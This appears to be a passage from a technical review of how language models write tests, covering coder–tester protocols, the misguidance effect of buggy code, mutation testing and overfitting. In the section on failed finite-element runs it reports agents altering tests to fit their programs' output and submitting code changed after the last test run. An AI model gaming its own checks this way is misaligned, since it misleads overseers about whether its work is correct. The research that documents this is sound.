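Other studies have found similar results. In *MIST-RL* (2026), a model wrote 20 tests for each HumanEval+ problem. The most useful quarter, typically the first five, accounted for over 85% of the suite's mutation score, the share of small deliberate faults that the tests detect. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the size of a model-written suite and the share of real bugs it detected.

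### Property-based tests

A property-based test checks a general rule on many random inputs instead of comparing individual outputs with expected values. A generator produces the inputs, and an assertion must hold for all of them. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries 100 inputs by default. For the range parser, a test could look like this:

```python
@given(st.integers(0, 1000), st.integers(0, 1000))
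def test_range(a, b):
    if a > b:
        with pytest.raises(Exception):
            parse_range(f"{a}-{b}")
    else:
        result = parse_range(f"{a}-{b}")
        assert result[0] == a and result[-1] == b
        assert len(result) == b - a + 1
```

The simpler draft fails this test because it returns an empty list whenever a is greater than b. After a failure, Hypothesis looks for a smaller input that still fails, so it would probably report "1-0" rather than something like "871-406".

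The tester can check a list of 500 numbers this way without writing it out. But the assertions are incomplete, like the divisibility check for leap years, and would accept [1, 1, 3] for "1-3".

The generator can also miss the inputs that matter, as the one above does by never producing "1-2-3". *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, all of a kind that ordinary random inputs almost never trigger. To find one, a model had to identify a rule in the documentation and generate inputs likely to make the code break it. When told to write property-based tests, models found 42.1% to 83.4% of the bugs.

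Properties and individual examples miss different faults, so it can help to use both. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 HumanEval problems whose standard solutions fail on edge cases. Each kind caught 11 of the faulty solutions, and together they caught 13. The researchers first removed tests with wrong expectations, so their results don't cover false alarms.

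Haeri and Ghelichi looked at false alarms as well as missed faults. Their property-based tester had only the ticket, yet it caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs, one more than the tester that got the specification as a paragraph. The rules were not essential for catching these faults, because random inputs reached most of the invalid cases. But two of the 15 sets of property tests rejected the trusted Roman numeral program because they required an error for "IIII". The specification forbids empty input and invalid characters, and the trusted program reads "IIII" as 4. "Invalid input raises an error" is a sensible property, but a tester without the rules has to decide what counts as invalid, and 4 is usually written as IV. No tester in the experiment wrote property tests from the rules, so the false alarms may be due more to the missing rules than to the type of test.

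Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, compared two systems in which a language model writes property-based tests for established software such as the PostgreSQL database and the Clang compiler. They examined 30 failures from each system and found that only 9 from the first and 4 from the second were real faults. They counted a failure as a false alarm if the test's expectation was wrong or concerned behaviour that the documentation leaves unspecified. A low share of real faults is unsurprising because mature programs have few to find. The first system still found 65 new bugs that maintainers confirmed, and the documentation stated the property behind 78% of its tests.

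A tester can catch some invented requirements by checking its properties against examples with known answers. In *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the tester derives properties from the task description and discards any that contradict the example tests supplied with the task. On 100 competition problems, this filter raised the accuracy of the model's checks from 87% to 93%. The full system reached 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of such problems, compared with 63.1% for the model alone and 72.8% for Self-Debugging. The filter can remove a property only if an example contradicts it, so a false requirement about "IIII" would remain unless an example included that numeral.

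### Where the rules stop helping

In AgentCoder and the finite element protocol, the coder and tester get the same specification. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments, only the tester gets the rules, and the coder sees them only through failing tests. The results therefore can't show how much of the gain would come from simply adding the rules to the ticket. That share could be large. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), supplying the missing details in descriptions of research ideas raised the share of implementations that passed all tests from 45% to 85%. Finding out what is missing is harder for a model. In *CONTRA* (2026), asking clarifying questions before writing code for under-specified tasks raised models' Pass@1 by only one or two points over direct prompting.

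The tickets also favour the tester with the rules, because Haeri and Ghelichi wrote them to leave out edge cases. The advantage disappeared when the descriptions were complete. On eight tasks where the difficulty lies in the algorithm, they found no faults in 45 programs, so neither tester had anything to catch. They also turned the public descriptions of 24 HumanEval problems into rules, which gave both testers essentially the same information. Five models wrote 360 programs for these problems, and 22 were faulty. The tester with the rules caught 13 of the faulty programs, and the tester without them caught 14. Each tester rejected 38 of the 202 correct programs by Claude models, so having the rules does not guarantee a false alarm rate near 0%. The HumanEval test is the closest comparison to a protocol in which both agents read the same specification. It gives no sign that rewriting a complete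 specification as a checklist improves the tests, although 22 faulty programs are too few to rule out a small benefit.

A model can draft the rules itself, with mixed results. Given only the ticket and a plain request for rules, Sonnet 4.6 mostly restated the ordinary behaviour, and tests based on its rules caught 47% of the faulty programs and rejected no correct ones. When Haeri and Ghelichi asked it to concentrate on errors and boundaries, the tests caught every faulty program but rejected correct ones in 33% of checks. One of its rules made the Roman numeral function case-sensitive, so a test rejected "iv". Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that a person would have to add or correct five rules across the eight tasks, which takes little writing but requires knowing how each function should behave.

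Requirements in real projects have similar gaps. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each with a test by the project's developers. The study hid the code that implements each requirement and asked agents to write a test. The agent with the highest pass rate wrote tests that ran successfully on the real program for 82.8% of the evaluated requirements. Only 33.8% of the evaluated requirements got a test from this agent that also detected every deliberate fault the developers' test detected.

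Qi and colleagues examined 200 tests that passed but missed some of these faults. Depending on the agent, 90% to 99% of the tests missed faults where the requirement left the starting state or the expected outcome unclear. In 120 cases, the agent could have found the missing information elsewhere in the project. For 17 requirements with unclear outcomes, one researcher added what the developers' test checked, such as that the whole response must match and not just the fields named in the text. The number of tests that detected every fault the developers' tests did then rose from 2 to 14.

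## What happens when the tester sees the code

In AgentForge, the tester reads the full source of the program it judges, and many other tools that write tests with language models also show the model the code. When the code is faulty, the tests tend to inherit the fault. The model needs an expected value for every input, and when it can see the program, it can get that value by tracing the code instead of applying the specification. The test then expects the program's output even if that output is wrong.

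An old bug in Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, is a good example. Java has several types for holding text: a `String` is fixed, while a `StringBuilder` holds text that a program is still assembling. The library's `equals` function should compare the characters and ignore the type. The buggy version looked like this:

```java
public static boolean equals(CharSequence cs1, CharSequence cs2) {
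    return cs1 == null ? cs2 == null : cs1.equals(cs2);
}
```

When the first value is a `String`, the built-in comparison at the end of the line returns false unless the second is a `String` too, even if the characters match. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave this version to a language model, which wrote a test along these lines:

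```java
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The model chose an input that exposes the bug but gave the wrong expected output, so the buggy function passes the test and a correct one fails it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the code in the prompt with a description of what the function should do, the new test expected the two texts to be equal and caught the bug.

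In a coder–tester protocol, nobody has checked the candidate program yet, so the tester can't rely on its output for the right answer. Copying a program's behaviour into a test is appropriate for regression tests, which developers write to record what working code does so that they notice if a later change breaks it.

The effect also shows up in the probabilities that models assign to tests. For a test T made up of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and a prompt containing the code C, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per token:

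S(T, C) = (1 / |T|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here |T| is the number of tokens in the test, and a higher score means a more probable test. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scoring model, tests that assert buggy behaviour averaged −1.21 when the prompt contained the buggy code and −1.31 when it contained the fixed code. A difference of 0.1 per token makes a test of 50 tokens about 150 times as probable. Tests that catch the bug scored higher with the fixed code (−1.23) than with the buggy code (−1.30). Two other scoring models gave the same pattern.

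### Tests written with and without the faulty program

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured how much seeing the code harms the tester's work. They used five models, all much weaker than the strongest models of 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 tasks that use 139 Python libraries.

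Each model first wrote ten solutions to every task. The researchers kept only programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's tests. They removed programs that failed more than half of the tests, because almost any tester would catch those. If several programs remained for a task, they used the one that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote tests from the task description alone, from the description and the faulty program, or from the program alone, each time in a fresh conversation. They could repair tests that did not compile, but they could not revise tests merely because the program failed them. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference implementation.

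Another condition imitated a user who asks a coding assistant for a function and then for its tests in the same conversation. The researchers placed the faulty program in the conversation history as the model's own earlier answer. The table shows the percentage-point change in fault detection compared with tests written from the task alone.

| Model | Task and faulty program in the prompt | Faulty program earlier in the conversation |
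|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −9.1 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −15.2 | −13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.2 | −17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −12.9 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −10.7 | −7.9 |

Overall, tests written independently detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Every difference in the table is statistically significant. The tester therefore needs its own conversation history without the program in it, and giving one model both roles in a single conversation isn't enough.

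Giving the tester the task description along with the code doesn't help much either. Tests written from the code alone detected only 1.9 points fewer faults on average than tests written from both, and the difference was not significant for any model.

Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompting techniques with the code still visible. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. In chain-of-verification prompting, it drafts tests, answers questions about them and corrects its mistakes. In the third technique, it summarises the code first. With all three, detection was still about 13 to 16 points lower than with the plain prompt that gave only the task. The study did not try these techniques without the code, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning would help a tester that sees only the specification.

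Neither the number of tests nor their line coverage explains the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests with chain-of-verification than from the task alone (7,789 compared with 4,374) but detected fewer faults. GPT-4.1-mini's tests covered 98.1% of lines when it saw only the task and 98.0% when it also saw the program, although its detection rate differed by 18 points. Line coverage was above 95% for every model in both of these conditions and in the shared conversation. It fell noticeably only when the models had the code without the task, and GPT-5-mini's fell the most, to 82.8%.

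The experiment used only faulty programs, so it could not measure false alarms. A tester without the code could catch more faults and also reject more correct programs. The better condition still missed three quarters of the faults, but the researchers had chosen faults that are hard to expose.

### Triggering a fault and detecting it

The `equals` test shows why tests with good coverage can still detect few faults. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if its expected value is also correct. The test with "abc" triggers the bug but doesn't detect it because its expected value is wrong.

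In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the task alone had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. Testers that saw the code were at least as good at finding inputs that trigger bugs, so their lower detection rates most likely came from wrong expected values. The researchers did not check those values directly.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap between triggering and detecting faults. The study used the same five models and collected 6,066 faulty programs, each of which failed fewer than a quarter of the available tests. A model that could see the faulty code wrote tests, from which the study selected suites that reached the highest possible coverage or mutation score. Depending on the measure, these suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults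 on average but detected only 1% to 2%.

The test-writing tool may partly explain such low detection. Hamidi and colleagues ran it in its default configuration, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues had changed it to repair only compilation errors. If the default version also revises tests that the program fails, it removes or alters the tests that detect faults.

Hamidi and colleagues then kept the inputs that triggered faults, hid the program and had the model write new expected values from the task description. For suites selected by mutation score, detection rose by 6.6 points on average. The largest gain, from 1.0% to 28.6%, was on GPT-5-mini's faulty programs for BigCodeBench. The original suites had triggered 77% of those faults, so most of the triggered faults still went undetected, even though the tester had inputs that exposed them and could no longer be misled by the code.

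Detection did not change for suites selected by line or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to replacing only the expected values and leaving the inputs alone. But they did the same with the suites selected by mutation score, so that doesn't explain the difference, and the average gain deserves some caution.

### Earlier evidence, and a stricter count

Researchers had noticed the problem in older models. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested eleven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3, on tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a larger collection of programming problems. They kept the tasks fixed and varied what was in the prompt. Several of them had also worked on AgentCoder, whose comparison with a single agent suggested the same problem but changed more than whether the tester could see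 the code. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks. The second column is the share of tests that accept the known solution, and the third is the share of faulty programs that those accurate tests detect.

| In the prompt | Accurate tests | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Task and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Task and incorrect code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
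| Correct code | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Incorrect code | 47.0% | 42.1% |

Adding correct code to the task made the tests only slightly more accurate, while adding incorrect code made them much less accurate. In the loop, it isn't known whether the candidate code is correct, so showing it to the tester risks making the tests much worse and at best slightly reduces false alarms.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether models are more easily misled by their own code. Replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered the accuracy of the tests by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the tester had written it. This is evidence against the idea that a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. But the pattern was uneven. On HumanEval, GPT-4's tests were slightly more accurate with incorrect code from elsewhere than with correct code, while its own incorrect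 code lowered their accuracy by 16.1 points. In the newer experiment, detection also dropped sharply when the faulty program appeared as the model's own answer.

To measure how far models were misled, Huang and colleagues counted the tests that pass on incorrect code. Zhao and colleagues object that a faulty program still gives the correct output for most inputs, so most of these tests are good. In their data, 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy code also passed on the fixed code. They therefore call a test misguided only if it passes on the buggy code and fails on the fixed code, and effective if it does the reverse.

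They applied this stricter definition to 318 functions with real bugs from 17 open-source Java projects, using 11 models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models saw the function's name and arguments, other parts of its class, and one of the inputs in the table, but no separate task description. The counts are averages per model configuration, and a configuration wrote about 3,500 tests when given the buggy code.

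| What the tester sees | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 |
| Fixed code | 16 | 304 |
| Buggy code and a description written from it | 146 | 122 |
| The description only | 113 | 187 |
| A description written after looking for mistakes | 87 | 230 |
| No code and no description | 64 | 95 |

Given buggy code, models wrote about eight times as many misguided tests and about two thirds fewer effective ones. Extended reasoning did not prevent this. Reasoning models averaged 173 misguided tests from buggy code, compared with 97 for the others, but they also wrote a larger number of effective tests when they had the fixed code. A model that can trace a program accurately will also trace its faults. In 2024, however, Huang and colleagues found no clear link between how well a model writes code and how easily incorrect code misleads it.

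Testers that saw neither the function's body nor a description (last row of the table) detected the bugs in 55 functions on average, compared with 45 for testers that saw the buggy code. But only 57% of the first group's tests passed on either version of the function, so many of their expected values were guesses that matched neither.

The rows with descriptions show that hiding the code works better than warning the model about it. The best descriptions came from asking a model to look for mistakes in the buggy code and then describe the intended behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues gave a tester similar instructions but left the code in view, the share of misguided tests stayed at about 3.8%. Descriptions can also preserve the original bug, as 48 of the 318 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and those 48 accounted for more than half of the functions with misguided tests. A tester in a coder–tester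 protocol already has a specification that was not derived from the candidate code, so it doesn't need to risk using such descriptions.

### What the code is good for

One argument for letting the tester read the program is that the code may contain branches that the specification gives no reason to expect, such as a faster method for lists longer than 1,000 items. A tester without the code would try such a list only by chance. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of 95 sources, includes CoverUp, a tool that measures how much of the code its tests cover and uses the result to guide further tests.

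However, coverage measures only code that exists. A single test for 2023 gives the one-line leap-year function full line coverage, because the missing century rule has no line to cover. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* likewise finds that coverage of buggy code is a poor guide to whether the tests will detect the bug. Testers also may not need to see the code to cover most of it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced correct code with descriptions, average line coverage rose slightly, from 71.5% to 75.1%. These were single functions, and seeing the code could matter more in larger programs with many hidden branches.

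The other argument concerns interfaces, since a test has to call functions in ways that they accept. Qi and colleagues always hid the code under test but varied whether the agent could read the rest of the project. Hiding the rest lowered the share of requirements with a passing test by 2.5 to 9.1 percentage points for the five configurations with high reasoning effort. The share with a test that caught every fault that the developers' test caught fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points.

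When GPT-6 Luna could see the surrounding code, 32% of its failed attempts were tests that called existing functions incorrectly, compared with 51% when it could not. The surrounding code therefore mainly helps tests to run, and a protocol can give it to the tester without showing the candidate.

The case for showing the tester the code is stronger once someone has established that the code is correct. Huang and colleagues got their best results by providing both the task and correct code. Reading the code also makes sense for a tester whose job is to protect finished code from later changes.

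### Running the program without reading it

The finite element protocol lets the tester call the candidate but not see its source. The tester can confirm that a function accepts the planned arguments and returns an array of the right shape, or check a property on hundreds of random inputs.

But a tester can copy a fault without reading the code, for example by calling the leap-year function with 1900 and writing the resulting True into a test. To prevent this, a protocol could require the tester to record an expected value and the rule behind it before calling the candidate on that input. If the output differs, the tester has to go back to the specification to decide whether the output or the expected value is wrong.

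Another option is to write all the tests before the program exists. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) does this for industrial controller programs, fixing the tests before the model writes any code and hiding them from the conversation in which it writes the code. Neither the coder nor the tester sees the other's work, but both can still misread the specification in the same way. The tester also can't write tests to investigate a particular candidate program.

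Withholding the source has to be enforced, since a compiled file can reveal a good deal about the code. In *SpecFirst* (2026), an agent has to write a specification for an existing program by using it, and may not disassemble it or search for its source. An automated judge checks the agent's commands and scores the run zero if it finds a violation. A coder–tester protocol could use the same check. However, *SpecFirst* can't show how a tester's verdicts are affected when it can only run the program, because the *SpecFirst* agent's task is to describe what the program does, which includes copying its output.

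None of these studies isolates the effect of letting the tester run a candidate without reading it. The closest evidence is a further experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which the tester received the error messages from tests that failed to execute and revised its suite over three rounds. Testers given only a description gained an average of 36 effective tests and 18 misguided ones, while testers given the buggy code gained 18 effective and 32 misguided. Execution feedback was therefore more useful without the source. But the tester could not call the function freely, and every version of the experiment included the feedback, so the comparison shows the effect of hiding the code, not of letting the tester run it. The finite element protocol does allow free calls, but it was never compared with an otherwise identical version in which the tester had no access to the candidate or could read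 all of it.

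## Test suites that pass wrong programs

Hiding the program from the tester stops the tester from copying the program's faults into the expected values, but a suite whose expected values are all correct can still pass a wrong program. The most detailed evidence on how this happens comes from Hamdi and colleagues, who examined every run in which a single agent tested its own code and then submitted a wrong program.

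### The 249 failed runs

Six models each attempted the 17 finite element tasks five times with SimpleAgent and five times with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that can also edit files and browse the web. Of the 1,020 runs, 677 ended with a correct program. Another 94 ended without a submission, nearly always because the agent ran out of tokens. The other 249 ended with a wrong program that the agent had checked in some way. None of these runs had a separate tester.

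Hamdi and colleagues first read more than 20 failed runs and used them to define six weaknesses in how the agents checked their work. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then labelled all 249 runs independently. Each model received the task, the record of what the agent did, the submitted program, the reference implementation and the evaluation results. The three models chose identical sets of labels for 104 runs. For the other 145, GPT-6 Astra chose the labels by reviewing the evidence and the three models' reasons, not by counting votes.

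| Weakness | Failed submissions | Effect of a separate tester |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow coverage | 182 (73.1%) | Reduces it |
| Reliance on general consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) | Mostly leaves it |
| Assumptions shared by the code and its tests | 71 (28.5%) | Reduces it |
| Tests altered to fit the output | 30 (12.0%) | Reduces it |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | Removes it |
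| Assertions too loose | 11 (4.4%) | Leaves it |

A run has about two labels on average, and 137 runs have both of the first two. The percentages cover only failed submissions, because nobody labelled the 677 successful runs. Many of the agents in those runs may have tested just as narrowly and happened to have a correct program, so the table can't show how likely narrow testing is to end in a wrong program.

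The labels are somewhat uncertain. Hamdi and colleagues measured agreement among the three judges on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.55 for loose assertions to 0.88 for late changes, and was 0.61 for narrow coverage. The judges also knew where each program had failed, so they could spot a missing test much more easily than the agent could.

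The last column assumes a tester like the one in the finite element protocol, which keeps its suite from one candidate to the next and is the only agent that can submit. The effects are inferred from the protocol's rules. In the coder–tester runs, 16 of 170 submissions passed the tester's whole suite but were wrong, and Hamdi and colleagues did not label those failures.

### Narrow coverage and general checks

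GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to calculate how a three-dimensional structure vibrates, and tested it only on a cube with its edges parallel to the axes. The program passed these tests but gave wrong results in the evaluation when the structure was divided into distorted pieces. The "narrow coverage" label applies to cases like this, where the agent never tried a relevant shape, load or output.

A separate tester picks its own inputs, so it is likely to try some cases the coder didn't consider. In one coder–tester run, Fable wrote a program for a material that can stretch a long way, and its first candidate matched a known solution for uniform stretching to about eleven decimal places. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and the candidate failed 7 of Astra's 15 tests.

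*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) measured this effect with planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans, and wrote tests for them. A second instance of the same model, in a fresh conversation, wrote tests from the specification. The researchers ran both sets of tests on 46 faulty versions of the services. The first instance's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, compared with 90.6% for the second instance's. When the second instance was then allowed to read the program and add tests, detection rose to 95.4%.

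The builder understood the specification, since its code was correct in every run, but its tests still missed these faults. For example, the document service uses a key to recognise a repeated payment request, and the specification ties that key to the user. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it, so a faulty version that tied the key to the login session passed the builder's tests every time.

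The second instance reduced the gaps in coverage but didn't eliminate them. On the equipment service, both sets of tests detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. Some of the gain may come from extra work, because the second instance used at least 67,000 extra tokens per run and the builder didn't get a similar number to improve its own tests.

The second weakness in the table, reliance on general checks, often occurs with narrow coverage. On the same vibration task as GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 checked that the structure's stiffness matrix was symmetric, that the structure responded correctly when it moved without changing shape, and that a scaling factor was right for a unit cube. Its program passed all three checks, which are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. GLM-5.2 treated these results as confirmation that the program was correct, but the program then failed on the distorted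 mesh.

General checks are still useful because failing one is strong evidence of a fault, even though passing one is only weak evidence that the numbers are right. After Fable's first correction to the stretching program, Astra moved the object's whole boundary by the same amount. The point inside should have moved with it but didn't, and Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative.

A separate tester can rely on general checks as easily as the coder can. Three symmetry checks would satisfy the submission rule. The tester may even be more likely to use them, because an exact expected value for a vibrating structure takes a long calculation, while a symmetry check takes one line. A protocol could deal with this by requiring at least one independently calculated number for each output.

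### Shared assumptions, altered tests and late changes

In a task about metal that becomes stronger as it deforms, Kimi K3 misinterpreted one of the material's parameters. It used the same interpretation to calculate its tests' expected values, so the tests passed, but the program failed four of the five evaluation checks. A tester with its own conversation doesn't inherit the coder's interpretation, but it can misread the specification in the same way. Keeping the test suite doesn't help in that case, because every later candidate is tested against the same wrong expected value.

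The 16 wrong coder–tester submissions may reflect this problem. Fifteen came from two tasks that depend on the formulas for the Specht element, a triangular piece used to model thin plates. One task requires the formulas themselves, and the other requires a full plate calculation without supplying them. All 20 coder–tester runs succeeded on the versions of the plate task that supplied the formulas. The testers evidently had trouble judging the same mathematics that the coders got wrong, although the results don't show whether both made the same mistakes.

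Kimi K3 also altered a test to fit its program's output. The test had the correct expected stress, and the program failed it. The model then replaced the expected value with a calculation that agreed with the program, and the test passed. Of the 30 submissions labeled as altering a test to fit the output, ten were Kimi K3's and none were GPT-5.6 Sol's.

With a separate tester, the coder can no longer edit the tests, but the tester still can. The tester may be less inclined to assume the program is right, because it didn't write it, but the rules don't prevent it from making the same change as Kimi K3. The protocol could require the tester to cite the relevant part of the specification whenever it changes an expected value, and to record the old value.

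The protocol removes only one weakness, untested late changes, because the tester runs its suite on the version it submits. The failed runs had no such safeguard. After its tests had passed, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated the permanent strain in a metal and submitted the new version without rerunning the tests. The new version produced a negative total, which is impossible for a quantity that can only accumulate. A tester's suite may still not cover the part that changed, but that is a separate problem of narrow coverage.

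Loose assertions are the rarest of the six weaknesses. In the vibration task, GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the displacement it was checking, so a program that returned all zeros would have passed. The submitted program failed all six evaluation checks. A separate tester can choose a bad tolerance just as easily, and a retained suite applies that tolerance to every candidate. Running the test on a program that returns zeros would have exposed the problem.

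### Planting faults to measure a suite

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. A mutant that no test kills survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

A correct leap-year function shows how this works:

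```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose the suite has four tests, which expect False for 2023, True for 2024, False for 1900 and True for 2000.

| Change to the function | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove both century conditions | Killed by 1900 |
| Remove `or year % 400 == 0` | Killed by 2000 |
| Replace `and` with `or` | Killed by 2023 |
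| Replace 400 with 200 | Survives |
| Replace 100 with 25 | Survives |

The suite misses the fourth mutant, which wrongly makes 1800 a leap year. Adding a test for 1800 would kill it. No test can kill the fifth mutant, because any year divisible by both 4 and 25 is also divisible by 100, so the mutant behaves exactly like the original function. Excluding this equivalent mutant, the suite's mutation score is three out of four. A suite that tested only 2023 and 2024 would execute the function's only line but kill just one of the four, which is why mutation scores are usually more informative than line coverage.

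The result depends on which faults the tool plants. According to *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), fixed rules such as swapping one operator for another often fail to reflect the variety of real faults, and researchers now use language models to write more realistic mutants. In a separate experiment in the finite element study, Fable and Astra each wrote tests for the Specht formulas in five trials, and every test accepted the reference implementation and rejected all the planted faults. As testers in the coder–tester protocol, the same two models approved eight wrong programs for that task. The conditions differed because the prompt in the separate experiment described which behaviours to test, but the perfect score on planted faults did not carry over to the real faults in the protocol.

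A more basic problem with mutation testing inside the loop is that the program to mutate may already be wrong. Mutants of the one-line leap-year function have a different divisor or comparison, but none of them has the century rule, so a suite can kill them all without testing a century year. If the suite does include 1900, that test fails on the unchanged program. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* treats mutation testing as inapplicable when the code under test is faulty, because mutation tools need a suite that passes on the original program, and the tests that expose a bug would have to be left out.

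In the same study, when models wrote tests from correct code, the correlation between a model's average mutation score and the share of real bugs its tests detected was 0.86 across 13 model configurations. Average branch coverage, the share of decision outcomes in the code that the tests reach, did equally well. Among suites written by the same model, the correlation was weak, so a high score is better evidence about a model than about a particular suite.

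Hamidi and colleagues compared mutation scores with coverage for tests that models wrote from faulty code. The models wrote 233,300 programs, some from deliberately defective descriptions, and 73,785 were faulty. Many of the faulty programs were easy to detect, and about 16% failed more than 99% of the available tests. The researchers kept only hard cases, with at most one per task for each model.

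Hamidi and colleagues built each suite for one of three measures: line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. They picked tests at random from those a model had written, kept each one that raised the suite's score, and stopped when it matched the score of the full collection. They repeated this 100 times for each fault. Suites selected for branch coverage triggered somewhat more faults than the others, but all three kinds detected almost none. On one of the four benchmarks, none of the three kinds triggered more faults than the same number of tests picked at random.

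Even with expected values rewritten from the task description, no model reached 30% on any benchmark. Most tests miss these faults, so a typical fault would be easier to catch. But a coder–tester loop is likely to catch the easy faults in the first round or two, leaving the tester with the harder ones at the end.

Once a candidate has passed every test, the tester can use mutants to look for gaps in the tests. Sion and April gave their second instance up to six mutants of the builder's program that had survived its tests, and let it write more tests to kill them. Out of 230 combinations of a fault and a run, this step, together with reading the program, caught 7 that the tests written from the specification had missed, but missed 27 that those tests had caught. Surviving mutants can therefore add to tests written from the specification but can't replace them, and the tester still has to get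 the expected value of each new test from the specification.

Another way to measure a suite is to run it on wrong programs that agents wrote. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for 619 tasks from real repositories. The usual check on a generated test is whether it fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix. *SWEPatchTest* also runs the tests on other correct and incorrect patches, and finds problems that the usual check misses.

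### Overfitting and hidden tests

A suite becomes less reliable once the coder has used it to revise the program. Many programs can pass the same tests, and the loop stops at the first one it finds, even if that program fails on other inputs. Such a program is overfitted to the tests.

*DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by keeping some inputs hidden. Its 136 tasks use Datalog, a language in which a program is a set of rules for deriving new facts from known ones. Each task has a demonstration instance, one set of input facts with the correct output. The coding agents had up to four turns. After each, the system ran the program on the demonstration instance and returned any compiler error or a sample of the differences from the correct output. It stopped when the output matched exactly, and only then ran the program on the hidden inputs.

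| Agent | Programs that matched the demonstration | Rejected by the hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT 5.6 Sol | 129.0 | 16.7 (12.9%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 131.7 | 15.0 (11.4%) |

The counts are averages over three runs of all 136 tasks. A program can match one instance and still be wrong. For example, a task might ask for every pair of towns connected by roads. If the longest route in the demonstration has three roads, a program that looks only for routes of up to three roads gives the right output, but it fails on a map where some towns are four roads apart. A correct program uses a recursive rule, which applies to its own results and so can follow a route of any length. Most of the agents' remaining errors were in recursive tasks.

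The hidden inputs may also have missed some wrong programs. When Li, Jiang and colleagues ran mutation testing on the reference programs, the inputs detected 1,440 of 1,521 mutants (94.7%). One hidden input per task would have detected only 1,246 (81.9%), and 57 of the tasks have just one.

Not all the rejected programs are overfitted in the strict sense. An agent might fit its program to the demonstration instance, or its first program might be wrong but happen to match. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) shows how common the second case can be. One tool wrote patches for real software issues and another wrote tests, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For 229 issues, the first patch passed the generated tests without revision, but 50 of these patches (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-4o, 33.0% failed. The paper calls this overfitting too, but nobody had adjusted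 those patches to pass the generated tests, so a weak test suite can account for the failures.

Hidden tests catch both kinds of wrong program because the coder can't tailor its code to them. The difference between pass rates on visible and hidden tests shows how much the visible tests overstate correctness. Sion and April found no difference for their three services, where the builder passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. Overfitting may be rare when the model is strong, the specification is precise and the program is small.

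In the finite element protocol, the tester's reports gradually reveal the suite to the coder, so after several rounds it is only partly hidden. A tester could hold some tests back and run them only on a candidate that has passed everything else. If the candidate fails and the coder gets a report, those tests are no longer hidden, and the tester needs new ones for the next candidate. Holding tests back doesn't help if the tester has misunderstood the specification, because the misunderstanding would affect all of its tests.

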